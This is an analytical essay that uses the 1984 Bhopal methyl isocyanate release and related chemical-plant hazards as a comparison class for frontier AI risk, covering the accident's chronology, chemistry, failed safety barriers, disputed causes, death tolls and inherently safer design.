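# Bhopal and other major chemical accidents as a comparison for frontier AI risk

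## Widespread use and single-site catastrophe

The chemical industry turns oil, gas, salt, air and minerals into plastics, fertilisers, solvents, medicines and pesticides, and it supplies most other factories with materials. Almost everyone alive uses its products daily, but its worst accidents have each happened at a single site. In the deadliest, on the night of 2–3 December 1984, a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, released tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic chemical. The gas killed thousands of people in the surrounding city, but most of the farmers who sprayed the plant's insecticides were elsewhere.

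That pattern bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). People who try to judge the dangers of AI usually compare it to an earlier technology, often electricity, which changed society slowly as people adopted it, or nuclear power, where one plant can contaminate a region. The chemical industry has features of both but fits neither description well. Its accidents are therefore worth studying as a possible third comparison, to see whether AI resembles the chemical industry more closely than it resembles electricity or nuclear power.

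### Terms

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to base expectations on. The choice of class can determine much of the conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, computers and the internet, and expect its effects to arrive over decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, disputes that gradual effects imply continuity with past technologies. Agreeing on the pace of adoption would not settle the risk of accidents, because a technology that spreads slowly can still cause a major accident in its first year.

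A hazard is anything that could do harm, while risk combines the size of that harm with its probability. Fifty tonnes of chlorine is the same hazard whether the valves containing it are sound or corroded, but the risk is much higher if they are corroded.

Inventory, the quantity of a dangerous substance at one place at one time, can differ a good deal from what a plant makes or sells in a year, as it did at Bhopal. Ayres and Rohatgi's *Bhopal* (1987) puts the American production of MIC by Union Carbide Corporation (UCC) at about 20,000 tonnes in 1980. Its subsidiary Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL), which ran the Bhopal plant, made 1,000 tonnes at its peak. Demand then fell, and the plant was running at barely half its capacity when the accident happened. One of its tanks nevertheless held 40 to 50 tonnes, more than two weeks' output at the plant's best rate, and that was the most that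 could escape from it.

Regulators call a large release, fire or explosion a major accident when it involves a dangerous substance and seriously endangers people or the environment, on or off the site. An event can qualify without killing anyone, and most major accidents are far less severe than Bhopal.

### Two pure types

The total harm from electricity in homes and factories grows as more people use it, but the largest single accident stays small, because a bad connection electrocutes one person or burns down one house. The yearly toll is roughly *n* × *p* × *h*, where *n* is the number of users, *p* is the chance that any one of them has an accident in a year, and *h* is the harm a typical accident does.

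Adoption also takes time. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electric power hardly showed in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from switching power sources until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new buildings, working practices and kinds of training. Such a delay helps safety because people see the early accidents and respond with fuses, insulation and wiring codes before most of the potential victims have electricity.

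A nuclear reactor is the opposite case. The harm its worst accident can do depends on the radioactive material in the core, the containment, the weather and the number of people living nearby, not on how many households buy the power or what they do with it. Even a reactor with a handful of customers poses its full hazard soon after the operator first runs it at power.

Higher demand for electricity makes a severe reactor accident more likely, because utilities build more reactors to meet it. If there are *N* reactors, each with a small yearly chance *q* of a severe accident, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which for small *q* is close to *N* × *q*. Wider use does not make an accident larger, so a policy that kept the number of customers low would not make one smaller.

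The two types are idealisations. Real grids draw on reactors and large dams, and a dam failure can flood a valley, so the electricity system as a whole is more dangerous than its sockets and motors. The distinction is still useful because it separates the number of people who use a technology from the size of its worst single accident.

### The mixed class

The mixed class consists of technologies that people use nearly everywhere but whose worst accidents need only one site. Chemicals are the example here. Some farmers breathe in pesticide while spraying, and if nothing else changes, the number harmed this way rises with sales. When a tank empties over a town, the harm comes from chemicals in storage, and in principle this could happen at a plant with one customer.

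Cefic, the trade association of the European chemical industry, calls chemicals an essential element of most everyday products. Its figures imply world sales of about €5.1 trillion in 2024, 3.6 times the total for 2004. China accounts for 46% of those sales and the European Union for 13%. Sales rise with prices as well as with use, so tonnage is a better measure of use. Plastics Europe (2025), the plastics producers' association, puts world plastics production at 430.9 million tonnes in 2024, up from 370.6 million in 2018. That is more than 50 kilograms a year for every person on Earth, from one branch of the industry. BASF, the German chemical company, reports that world chemical production, excluding pharmaceuticals, rose 3.6% in 2025.

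The number of sites with a dangerous inventory is tiny by comparison. The European Union's law on major accidents, the Seveso III Directive, applies to any site where listed substances may be present above set quantities. It covered 11,059 sites in the 27 member states in 2022, a third of them in Germany, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). The comparable US scheme, the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, covers about 12,000 sites, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet for Communities*. The two schemes use different lists and quantities, so their sum is only a rough figure, but together they cover some 23,000 sites for about 790 million people, or roughly one site for every 34,000 users of chemical products.

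Both totals include many sites that are not chemical plants. In the EU, the most common activities at these sites are power generation and supply (15%), fuel storage (11%), and wholesale and retail trade (9%). The American sites include oil refineries and chemical manufacturers, as well as water-treatment works, food and drink factories, and farm suppliers. A food factory can qualify because of the ammonia in its refrigeration system. Dangerous stocks of chemicals have spread to some extent with their ordinary use, and many of the firms that hold them would not say they are in the chemical business.

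### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Calling the danger of chemicals "concentrated" is ambiguous, because the word can mean few operators, few sites, or a large hazard at each site. An industry can be concentrated in one of these senses but not the others.

The chemical industry is spread across many operators. The trade magazine C&EN ranks the world's 50 largest chemical companies, and Adsale CPRJ puts their combined chemical sales in 2024 at US$1.014 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world total. A regulator who dealt only with those 50 would miss most of the industry, including many companies little known outside it.

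The industry also has many sites for inspectors to cover. The European Commission reports that, on average over 2019–2022, inspectors visited 65% of the EU's most heavily regulated sites at least once a year. Authorities set the frequency of visits to the rest by assessing the hazard at each site. Nuclear regulators have far fewer sites to inspect, since the world has only a few hundred power reactors.

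The hazard varies widely between sites. The Seveso III Directive divides them into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and 43% (about 4,750) are in the upper tier. Every operator has a general duty to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Upper-tier operators must also prepare a safety report and an internal emergency plan, according to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022).

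Accident records suggest that the tiers reflect a real difference in risk. The Commission's figures, in EU Monitor's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), show 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, nearly 30 a year, with around 70% of them at upper-tier sites. If the ratio of upper-tier to lower-tier sites was about the same then as it is now, an upper-tier site had a major accident roughly three times as often as a lower-tier one. Some of that gap may come from better reporting at the larger sites.

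Even in the upper tier, not every site could cause a disaster like Bhopal, because the harm from a release depends on who is nearby as well as on what the site holds. Authorities may excuse an upper-tier site from having an external emergency plan, most often because they judge that the effects of an accident would stop at the site boundary or would pose no risk to health or the environment. The American scheme makes a similar allowance. Under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the lightest duties apply to a process that has had no accident with off-site consequences in the previous five years and has no public receptors, such as schools or hospitals, within reach of its worst-case release.

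EPA estimates that about 131 million people, close to two in five Americans, live within three miles of a regulated site. Three miles is a fixed distance used for counting. Many releases would never travel that far, while a bad one could go further. The estimate therefore shows how many people live near dangerous chemicals, but gives little indication of how many of them a particular accident could reach.

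The chemical industry has many operators and many sites, but only a minority of the sites carry a catastrophic hazard. Nuclear power has fewer operators and fewer sites, and nearly every site carries a large hazard. With household electricity, practically everyone is an operator, but no single user can do much damage. To prevent the worst accidents, a chemical regulator must first find the catastrophic hazards among thousands of sites, whereas a nuclear regulator already knows where to look. Some of the hazardous chemical sites belong to firms that sell fertiliser or freeze fish and don't think of themselves as part of the chemical industry.

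### Why the distinction matters for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If such a model could cause its worst harm from a single site, slow adoption elsewhere would not limit that harm. At Bhopal, demand for the insecticide was weak, but the tank still held enough toxic chemical to cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly from deployment rather than development. That is plausible for harms that grow with use, but it offers little reassurance about a harm that doesn't depend on widespread use.

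A single site could be a developer that uses an AI model in its own work. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the developer ever releases the model, and the model may have no outside customers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's behaviour. A site could then be anywhere someone has enough computing power. The number of possible sites jumps on the day of release, well before most organisations have worked out how to use the model.

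Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, and that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They also point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. They propose strengthening society's defences rather than restricting the models. Adoption figures cannot show whether any AI model carries a hazard on the scale of a full tank of MIC.

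## The Bhopal gas release of 2–3 December 1984

The full tank at Bhopal was E610, one of three stainless-steel tanks that UCIL had buried in concrete at its pesticide plant. On 22 October 1984 the plant distilled its last batch of MIC into E610 and shut down the MIC production unit. UCC later put the tank's contents at 41 tonnes and the Indian government's scientists put them at 42, according to *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin. The plant was due to close permanently on 31 December, and the staff planned to turn the leftover MIC into insecticide before then. But the unrest and curfew that followed Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's assassination on 31 October delayed this work until the end of November.

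Operators moved MIC out of a tank by letting in nitrogen until the pressure pushed the liquid down a transfer pipe. They tried this with tank E610 on 30 November and again on 1 December, but the pressure did not rise even with every outlet valve shut. Gas was probably escaping through a vent-line valve that no longer sealed. Nearly all the MIC was still in the tank on the evening of Sunday 2 December.

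### The night

That evening a supervisor told an operator, R. Khan, to wash out some pipes in the MIC unit with a water hose. Ayres and Rohatgi date the order to 9:30 p.m. and the start of the washing to about 10:30. Ball (2010), in *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster*, writes that water had been running into tank E610 for at least four hours by 11:30, so the two chronologies disagree by about three hours. Roughly a tonne of water got into the tank, but investigators still dispute whether it came from Khan's hose.

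The night shift started at 11 p.m. and found the tank's gauge at 10 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, up from 2 psi half an hour earlier. The recommended range was 2 to 3 psi. The temperature was above 20 °C. S. Dey, the control-room operator, and S. Qureshi, the MIC supervisor, both assumed that the instruments were faulty. They had some reason to, because many gauges at the plant were faulty, and high readings were common because operators pressurised the tanks to move MIC.

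At about 11:30 workers nearby felt their eyes sting, a familiar sign of a small MIC leak, and went looking for it. One of them, V. N. Singh, reported a drip to Qureshi at 11:45. Qureshi decided to deal with it after the tea break, and later said he had understood it to be a water leak. When Dey next checked the gauge, at 12:40 a.m., the pressure was approaching 40 psi and the temperature had passed 25 °C, the top of the thermometer's scale.

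Within five minutes the tank was rumbling and the concrete around it had cracked, which Ayres and Rohatgi take as a sign of temperatures approaching 400 °C. The relief valve opened as designed and released the gas into the vent system. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, give the valve's setting as 40 psi and the tank's test pressure as 60 psi, so the tank could have burst if the valve had stuck shut. Equipment further along the vent line was supposed to protect the city from the gas.

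Qureshi turned off the washing hose at 12:45 a.m. Five minutes later, with gas visibly pouring from the stack, Dey sounded the alarm. At 1 a.m. Qureshi telephoned the assistant plant manager, who ordered the staff to light the flare and learned that they couldn't. Most of the workers had left by then. The plant manager first heard of the release at 1:45, from the city magistrate. Gas may have kept escaping until 2:30.

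Investigators later estimated that 12.5 tonnes of residue remained in the tank, and Loss Prevention Bulletin infers from this that 28 to 30 tonnes escaped in about two hours. The National Research Council's *Bhopal and Chemical Process Safety* (2012) gives more than 40 tons, but that is roughly everything the tank held and does not account for the residue. MIC vapour is about twice as dense as air, so the cloud sank and spread along the ground. Nobody inside the plant died. According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014), makeshift homes stood right beside the plant, and the railway station was less than 2 km away.

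### Water, iron and heat

MIC is a small molecule, CH₃–N=C=O, that boils at 39.1 °C and reacts readily with water:

CH₃NCO + H₂O → CH₃NH₂ + CO₂

MIC reacts with water to form methylamine and carbon dioxide, giving off heat. The methylamine can then react with a second molecule of MIC to form dimethylurea, giving off more heat. The carbon dioxide helps to explain the early pressure readings. A tonne of water reacting fully produces about 1,300 cubic metres of carbon dioxide at room temperature and pressure, and tank E610 had perhaps 14 cubic metres of free space above the liquid.

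MIC also reacts with itself. Three molecules can join into a ring, the trimer, or many can join into a long chain, and both reactions release heat. Fairly pure MIC can sit for months without reacting much, but iron compounds catalyse the reactions and warmth speeds them up. Ayres and Rohatgi report that trimer forms up to 200 times faster at 25 °C than at 0 °C. The iron may have come in with the water, as rust from the plant's carbon-steel vent pipes. It may also have come from the tank itself, because commercial MIC contains traces of phosgene, which reacts with water to make hydrochloric acid, and the acid could have attacked tiny flaws in the stainless steel.

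Together, these reactions caused a runaway, in which heat built up faster than it could escape and each rise in temperature sped up the reactions.

A rough heat balance shows how little water it took. The heat needed to warm a liquid is its mass times its specific heat times the rise in temperature. Using Ball's specific heat for MIC, 1,188 joules per kilogram per degree, warming 41 tonnes from 15 °C to the boiling point takes

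41,000 kg × 1,188 J/(kg·K) × 24.1 K ≈ 1.2 GJ.

Ayres and Rohatgi give the heat from the water reaction as 3,700 BTU per pound of water, or 8.6 GJ per tonne. Ball's figure of 65.1 kilojoules per mole comes to 3.6 GJ per tonne, probably because it covers only the first step of the reaction. Ayres and Rohatgi also give the heat per pound of MIC, and the ratio of their two figures implies that each molecule of water uses up two of MIC, so their figure includes the second step. E610 held more than ten molecules of MIC for every molecule of water, which was enough for the second step, so the higher figure is likely to be the better one. On either figure, the tonne of water supplied at least three times the heat needed to bring the whole tank to its boiling point. Between about 140 and 325 kilograms of water would have been enough, depending on the figure used.

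Boiling the MIC away takes much more heat than warming it. Neither source gives the heat of vaporisation, but an estimate from Trouton's rule, which works for many liquids, is about 0.48 MJ per kilogram, or 13.5 GJ for 28 tonnes. The water reaction alone does not supply that much heat. Ayres and Rohatgi calculate that the reaction of 1.5 tonnes of water could have vaporised 50 tonnes of MIC on its own, but by their own heat figure it yields about 13 GJ, roughly half of the Trouton estimate for 50 tonnes.

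The rest of the heat came from MIC reacting with itself to form a trimer. This reaction releases 540 BTU per pound, or 1.26 MJ per kilogram, and Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that about a third of the MIC polymerised. A third of 41 tonnes gives about 17 GJ, at least twice as much as the water reaction supplied. The water set off the trimer reaction by warming the tank and bringing in or releasing the catalyst.

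### Ball's stability model

The heat balance shows that there was enough energy but not how suddenly the reaction would take off, or whether a colder tank would have stayed calm. Ball studied this with a standard model from reactor design, the stirred flow reactor, in which reactant flows steadily into a well-mixed vessel and the products flow out. One equation tracks the concentration of reactant, *c*, and the other the temperature, *T*:

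*V* d*c*/d*t* = −*V c k*(*T*) + *F*(*c*₀ − *c*)

*V C* d*T*/d*t* = *H V c k*(*T*) − (*F C* + *L*)(*T* − *T*ₐ)

*V* is the reacting volume, *F* the flow, *c*₀ the concentration flowing in, *C* the heat capacity per unit volume, *H* the heat released per mole, *L* the rate of heat loss and *T*ₐ the temperature of the surroundings. In the second equation, the first term on the right is the heat produced and the second is the heat removed. Heat removal grows linearly with temperature, but heat production grows much faster because the reaction rate *k*(*T*) rises exponentially. According to Ball's figures, water reacts with MIC about seven times faster at 20 °C than at 0 °C.

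Engineers often plot the two heat terms against temperature to find where they cross. With surroundings at 292 K (19 °C), they cross at about 305 K, seven degrees below the boiling point, which suggests that the tank would warm to the crossing point and stay there.

Ball objects that a crossing point shows where the system could rest, but not whether it would stay there after a small disturbance, so she tested the resting state's stability. It is stable with surroundings near 286 K (13 °C), her estimate of E610's temperature in the preceding months. At 290.15 K (17 °C) it loses stability at a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillation. The oscillations here are large from the start. Reactant accumulates, the temperature shoots up and burns it off, and the cycle begins again. A real tank would never complete the first cycle, because the temperature rise would take the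 liquid far past its boiling point. Just below 17 °C, a large enough disturbance can also set off a runaway.

If this is right, a few degrees of cooling separated a safe tank from a dangerous one. There are good reasons not to rely on the number, though. E610 was a closed tank with water leaking in and no steady outflow. Ball replies that the "reactor" can be a small zone around the point where the water entered, with the rest of the MIC acting as coolant. This handles the lack of stirring reasonably well but the heat less well, because the model treats the coolant's temperature as set from outside, while the heat balance above shows that the reaction could boil the coolant itself.

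Ball also had to estimate the flow, the heat loss and the incoming concentration from sparse data, and she left out the trimer reaction. The months of calm at 13 °C do not support the model either, since as far as anyone knows no significant amount of water was entering the tank then. Ayres and Rohatgi put the tanks' usual temperature at about 20 °C, which is already above her threshold of 290 K (about 17 °C). The model plausibly explains why the final rise was so abrupt, but the threshold is a calculated value that nobody has measured as a safe limit for a tank of MIC.

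### The state of the barriers

A safety barrier is equipment or a procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Tank E610 had at least seven, and most were out of action, largely because of cost-cutting. The table's details come mainly from Loss Prevention Bulletin and Ayres and Rohatgi.

| Barrier | What it was for | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keeping the MIC near 0 °C, where it reacts slowly | Off since June 1984, with no refrigerant in it |
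| Temperature alarm | Alerting the control room if the tank warmed past about 11 °C | Useless, because the unrefrigerated tank was always warmer than that |
| Spare tank, E619 | Taking MIC from a tank in trouble | Held less than a tonne, but its gauge read about 20% full; nobody opened the connecting valve |
| Vent gas scrubber | Neutralising escaping MIC with caustic soda | Idle; operators tried to start it during the release |
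| Flare tower | Burning gas that came through the vents | Cut off, because a corroded length of pipe was missing |
| Water curtain | Knocking down gas up to 12–15 metres above the ground | Too low: the gas came out at over 30 metres |
| Public siren | Warning the neighbourhood | On for five minutes from 12:50 a.m., then silent until about 2:30 |

The tanks had no high-pressure alarm. Tank E610 was also over 80% full, according to *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014), when the design called for less than 50%.

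Macleod argues that the plant could have avoided the catastrophe, or made it much less severe, if every system had worked as designed. Ayres and Rohatgi think that a very serious accident would probably have happened anyway. They have the stronger argument about the scrubber and the flare, the equipment at the end of the vent line. The gas came out at an average of 14 or 15 tonnes an hour. Ayres and Rohatgi give the scrubber's capacity as about eight tonnes an hour in one place and 86 kilograms an hour in another, and even the larger figure is only about half the flow. The National Research Council reports that the scrubber's caustic soda was warm the next morning, so it may have absorbed a little of the gas. Macleod believes that the flare could have greatly reduced the harm, but it was not designed for a release of that size, and Ayres and Rohatgi believe that lighting it in so large a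 stream of gas would have caused a violent explosion.

Macleod's case is stronger for the barriers that act early, such as refrigeration. In a cold tank, the reactions would have begun far more slowly and the temperature alarm would have been useful again. An alarm at 11 °C might have given operators hours to find the water and shut it off, or to open the valve to the spare tank. The colder liquid could not have absorbed all the heat, however, because warming 41 tonnes from 0 °C to boiling takes 1.9 GJ, well below what a tonne of water releases by reacting.

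UCIL's procedure was to turn off the outside siren soon after it sounded, so as not to alarm the neighbours over small leaks. Ayres and Rohatgi call the decision to follow that procedure the worst error of the night. But leaving the siren on would not have been enough by itself, because it sounded about 20 times a week and residents had no way of knowing what it meant. The police told people to run, and many who did breathed in more gas. According to the United Nations University, lying on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over the face gave effective protection. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a loudspeaker truck giving that advice would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

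### How the water got in

Investigators for UCC and for the Indian government both concluded that water had reacted with the MIC in E610. They also agreed that the safety barriers were in poor condition. At a news conference in March 1985, the company conceded that the refrigeration, an alarm system and the flare had not been working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. The two sides disagreed about how the water had entered and who was at fault.

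The Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which investigated for the Indian government, blamed the pipe-washing. Khan was flushing lines more than 100 metres from the tank. The water should have run out through small drain valves called bleeders, but two were clogged and the other two only partly clear, according to EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India*. The water backed up, leaked past an isolation valve into one vent pipe, crossed a "jumper" line into a second, and ran down into E610. A metal plate called a slip blind, inserted beside the isolation valve, would have stopped the water. Khan said nobody had inserted one, and both inquiries accepted this.

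To reach the tank, the water would have had to climb seven metres and travel about 150 metres, and critics doubt that the hose had enough pressure or that all the valves on the way were open. Two months later, investigators drilled into the vent pipe at its lowest point and found no water. Macleod replies that no one knows which valves the workers had opened, and that the runaway reaction could have blown the pipe dry.

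UCC eventually argued that the release was caused by sabotage. The fullest statement of its case is a 1988 paper by Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, who claimed "virtual certainty" that someone had connected a hose directly to the tank. In his account, a disgruntled off-duty employee who meant only to spoil a batch removed a pressure gauge and attached the hose in its place. The evidence was a missing gauge, a running hose, altered log sheets and reports of commotion around the tea break. This evidence is circumstantial, and the workers on shift that night strongly dispute it. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* points out that Kalelkar had been on UCC's own investigating team. The company also had a large legal interest in his conclusion, since its defence was that no safety system can protect against deliberate malice.

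Part of UCC's argument was that only a deliberate act could have put so much water into a sealed tank. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports Indian scientists' reply that much less water could have started the reaction. The energy figures partly support them. Turning just under one tonne of MIC into trimer, little more than 2% of the tank's contents, releases the 1.2 GJ needed to bring the rest to the boil, so a small amount of water with a good catalyst could in principle have been enough. In support of UCC's argument, chemists reproduced the residue found in tank E610 by adding water all at once to MIC and chloroform. Macleod accepts that result but notes that other routes might have produced the same residue.

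Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, proposed another explanation in his 2016 book *Rethinking Bhopal*. It starts with tank E610's failure to hold pressure. The vent valve above the tank was carbon steel, which rusts, and rust turns MIC vapour into solid trimer that stops a valve from sealing. The plant's original design kept the vent pipes dry with a constant flow of nitrogen. When the transfer pumps proved unreliable, the staff began using nitrogen pressure to move the MIC instead, which meant closing the vent valves and interrupting that flow. The pipes rusted, trimer built up, and workers began flushing it out with water.

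Bloch believes that on the Sunday night, with no maintenance crew on shift, operators tried to flush the vent valve in place. They connected a hose at the nearest point, which left only one hand-operated valve between the water and the MIC. That valve was also full of trimer, so when the workers turned the handle they felt resistance and thought it was closed. The water then cleared the plug and drained into the tank.

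Bloch and Vaughen support this with samples from the pipe that had filled E610. The samples contained 12 to 16% chloroform, against a permitted maximum of 0.5%. A blocked vent would have created back-pressure in the still that purified the MIC, driving chloroform over with the product. Macleod, however, attributes the chloroform to the plant running the still hotter than usual while shutting down, so it is not conclusive. The failure to pressurise the tank is better evidence, because it gave the operators a reason to work on that valve.

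Bloch's explanation also accounts for most of UCC's evidence without a saboteur. If workers removed a gauge and connected a hose close to the tank, they may have been trying to restart production. His explanation also doesn't require water to have travelled a long way uphill, as the pipe-washing account does. But no witness has described the attempt, and the leak through the hand-operated valve is inferred from the state of the valves around it. Bloch's account is the most convincing of the three, mainly because it gives the people involved an ordinary motive.

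Other, less popular theories are that water and other contaminants seeped in over several weeks, or that someone confused a water hose with a nitrogen hose. A thorough independent inquiry might have settled the matter in 1985, but none took place. UCC's first investigators had no access to the employees who had been there. The Madhya Pradesh state government appointed a judge to investigate but dissolved his commission a year later. Loss Prevention Bulletin cites a press report from the time that Indian government lawyers feared the commission's findings would weaken the compensation claim.

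### Counting the dead

Published death tolls for Bhopal range from under 2,000 to over 16,000. Much of that spread comes from counting different things.

The lowest death tolls cover the first days. The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259. In 1987, Ayres and Rohatgi estimated at least 1,750 deaths and probably as many as 2,500. They warned that many people had died after fleeing to places where nobody was systematically identifying bodies. Nearly 400,000 people left the city that night and in the days after, so the number of uncounted deaths could be large.

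The government of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths related to the gas, according to the encyclopedia article *Bhopal disaster*. The National Research Council makes a narrower claim, that close to 3,800 people were killed immediately.

The long dispute over compensation produced higher official figures. In a 2006 affidavit to the Supreme Court, the Indian government put the dead at 15,248, the figure that Loss Prevention Bulletin uses for people killed as a direct result of the release. When the government asked the same court in 2010 to increase the settlement with UCC, it gave 5,295. The counts probably differ because they required different levels of proof that the gas had caused each death. Claimants had to show that the gas had killed their relative, which is hard when someone dies of lung disease years later in a poor district where lung disease is common. Macleod describes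 how families spent much of their compensation on the medical and legal costs of meeting that standard.

Unofficial estimates are higher still. *Bhopal disaster* repeats an estimate of 8,000 deaths within two weeks and another 8,000 or more since. The abstract of a book in the American criminal-justice library NCJRS (1988) gives a range of 2,500 to 10,000. The two-week estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the official count of 2,259, because it covers roughly the same period and is more than three times as high. Unrecorded deaths among people who had fled could explain some of that gap, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

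Sources agree more closely on the number of injured. They quote the 2006 affidavit as giving either 554,895 or 558,125, a difference of less than 1%. The total covers everything from sore eyes to permanent disability. About 3,900 people had severe, permanent injuries and 38,478 had temporary partial ones, so more than nine in ten were in neither group. Some of the rest were probably worse off than the records suggest, because officials at first classed lung damage as a minor injury, though it turned out to be disabling.

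The early counts of about 2,000 to 4,000 deaths are the fairest to use when comparing Bhopal with other industrial accidents, because tolls for explosions and fires seldom include people who died years later. But they almost certainly understate how many people the gas killed in total.

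## Dangerous intermediates that are never sold, and AI models kept inside the developer

The Bhopal plant sold farmers carbaryl, an insecticide that Union Carbide marketed as Sevin. The plant made MIC as an intermediate and used it up in producing carbaryl, so a farmer could spray Sevin for years without being exposed to MIC.

### From phosgene to carbaryl

The process started with phosgene, a poisonous gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War. UCIL made it on site from chlorine and carbon monoxide, and brought in the other main ingredient of MIC, monomethylamine, by tanker. As the economic historian Tyabji (2012), in *Hazard Concerns*, describes the process, the two reacted as vapours to form methyl carbamoyl chloride:

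COCl₂ + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NHCOCl + HCl

The plant cooled the products in chloroform, recycled the leftover phosgene, and then heated the methyl carbamoyl chloride until it split into MIC and more hydrogen chloride:

CH₃NHCOCl → CH₃NCO + HCl

A still separated the MIC from the chloroform and fed it to the storage tanks. In the last step, operators added MIC gradually to an excess of 1-naphthol in a warm solvent:

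CH₃NCO + C₁₀H₇OH → C₁₀H₇OCONHCH₃

The reaction that turned MIC into the insecticide carbaryl converted more than 95% of the ingredients. The reactive N=C=O group that makes MIC so dangerous became part of a much more stable molecule. By molecular weight, making 100 tonnes of carbaryl takes about 28 tonnes of MIC, so the 41 tonnes in tank E610 would have made roughly 140 tonnes of carbaryl.

Carbaryl is far less dangerous to breathe than MIC. In tests reported in the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the concentration in air that kills half of a group of rats was more than 3.4 milligrams per litre, which places carbaryl in the least toxic of four categories for inhalation. For MIC, emergency planners use 5 parts per million, or about 0.012 milligrams per litre, as the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe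 for an hour without life-threatening effects, according to the National Research Council's *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience*. The first figure is nearly 300 times the second, but this ratio overstates the difference because it compares a lethal concentration for rats with a safety limit for people. Carbaryl is also a solid, so a spill does not drift across a city as MIC vapour can.

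Manufacturers did sometimes sell MIC to other manufacturers. UCC's plant at Institute, West Virginia, shipped it to customers in France, India, Brazil and the United States, who used it to make their own pesticides, but farmers and gardeners never bought MIC itself.

### Stock and sales

The quantity of MIC in storage is roughly the plant's daily use multiplied by the number of days' supply that its managers choose to hold:

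inventory = daily use × days of supply

At Bhopal's peak rate of just under three tonnes a day, the MIC in E610 was about two weeks' supply, and at the slower pace of 1984, closer to four. A second tank, E611, held another 21 tonnes, according to Ayres and Rohatgi. Falling sales reduce the first term in the formula, but if the tank is already full, the second term rises and the hazard stays the same.

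Tyabji reports that during the design stage UCIL's managers argued for storing only a nominal amount of MIC, sized to what the next step of the process needed. UCC wanted large tanks because it planned to sell MIC to industrial customers in India and elsewhere in Asia. Its engineers also had an incentive to copy the tank design they already had at Institute. UCC prevailed, and Bhopal got three tanks of 57,000 litres each. The sales UCC hoped to make therefore influenced the size of the hazard, but the tanks stayed the same size however demand turned out.

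The Institute plant had a better reason to store MIC. Its pesticide units ran on different schedules, some all year and others for only four or five months, and together they used between 5,000 and 100,000 pounds of MIC a day (2 to 45 tonnes). The MIC unit ran best without interruption, and operators could vary its rate only about threefold. The plant therefore stored up to 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes) to cover the difference between what the MIC unit made and what the pesticide units used. The National Research Council equates that amount to ten days of normal production or three days of high production.

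In the early 1990s Rhône-Poulenc, the owner at the time, calculated that if the plant's underground tank released all 253,600 pounds (115 tonnes) of MIC, life-threatening concentrations could reach nine miles away.

### Doing without the tank

Engineers use the term "inherently safer design" for removing or shrinking a hazard rather than adding barriers around it. Trevor Kletz, the British chemical engineer most closely associated with the idea, summed it up as "what you don't have can't leak" (quoted in the editorial in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal*, 2014).

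The National Research Council lists four ways to reduce the hazard itself: substitute a less hazardous material, minimise the quantity, moderate the conditions, and simplify the plant. It counts refrigeration as a way of moderating conditions, though the fit is awkward because someone can switch a refrigerator off, as UCIL did. Passive controls such as a wall around a tank, active ones such as sprinklers, and procedures such as operator training leave the hazard in place and are meant to contain it.

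Reversing the order of the reactions would have eliminated MIC while using the same ingredients. If 1-naphthol reacts with phosgene first, it forms a chloroformate, which then reacts with monomethylamine to give carbaryl. UCC made carbaryl this way at Institute until 1977.

Ayres and Rohatgi write that the industry rejected this order because it would have meant storing phosgene. In the hazard ratings they quote, phosgene and MIC both get the top score of 4 for health. MIC scores higher than phosgene for flammability (4 against 0) and instability (3 against 2). Phosgene is therefore less likely to start a fire or a runaway reaction, but it boils at about 8 °C, so it would escape from a leaking tank even more readily than MIC.

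Avoiding phosgene storage is not a convincing reason for choosing MIC, though. Both routes use one molecule of phosgene for each molecule of carbaryl, and Bhopal had a phosgene tank anyway. UCC's inspectors reported in 1982 that the tank's pressure gauge was bad.

The National Research Council gives more ordinary reasons for the change at Institute. The chloroformate process corroded equipment and produced a lot of waste, and new federal laws on air and water pollution were making waste more expensive. After the switch to MIC in 1978, the yield of carbaryl rose from 86% to 92%. Tyabji adds that UCC considered the old process labour-intensive and unsuitable for continuous operation.

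The National Research Council suggests that the switch might well have reduced the plant's overall risk, depending on how much damage the pollution did and how likely a large MIC release was. That may be true of average yearly harm. But the switch removed steady pollution, which grows with output, and introduced a small chance of killing thousands of people at once. Combining the two into a single risk figure hides this difference.

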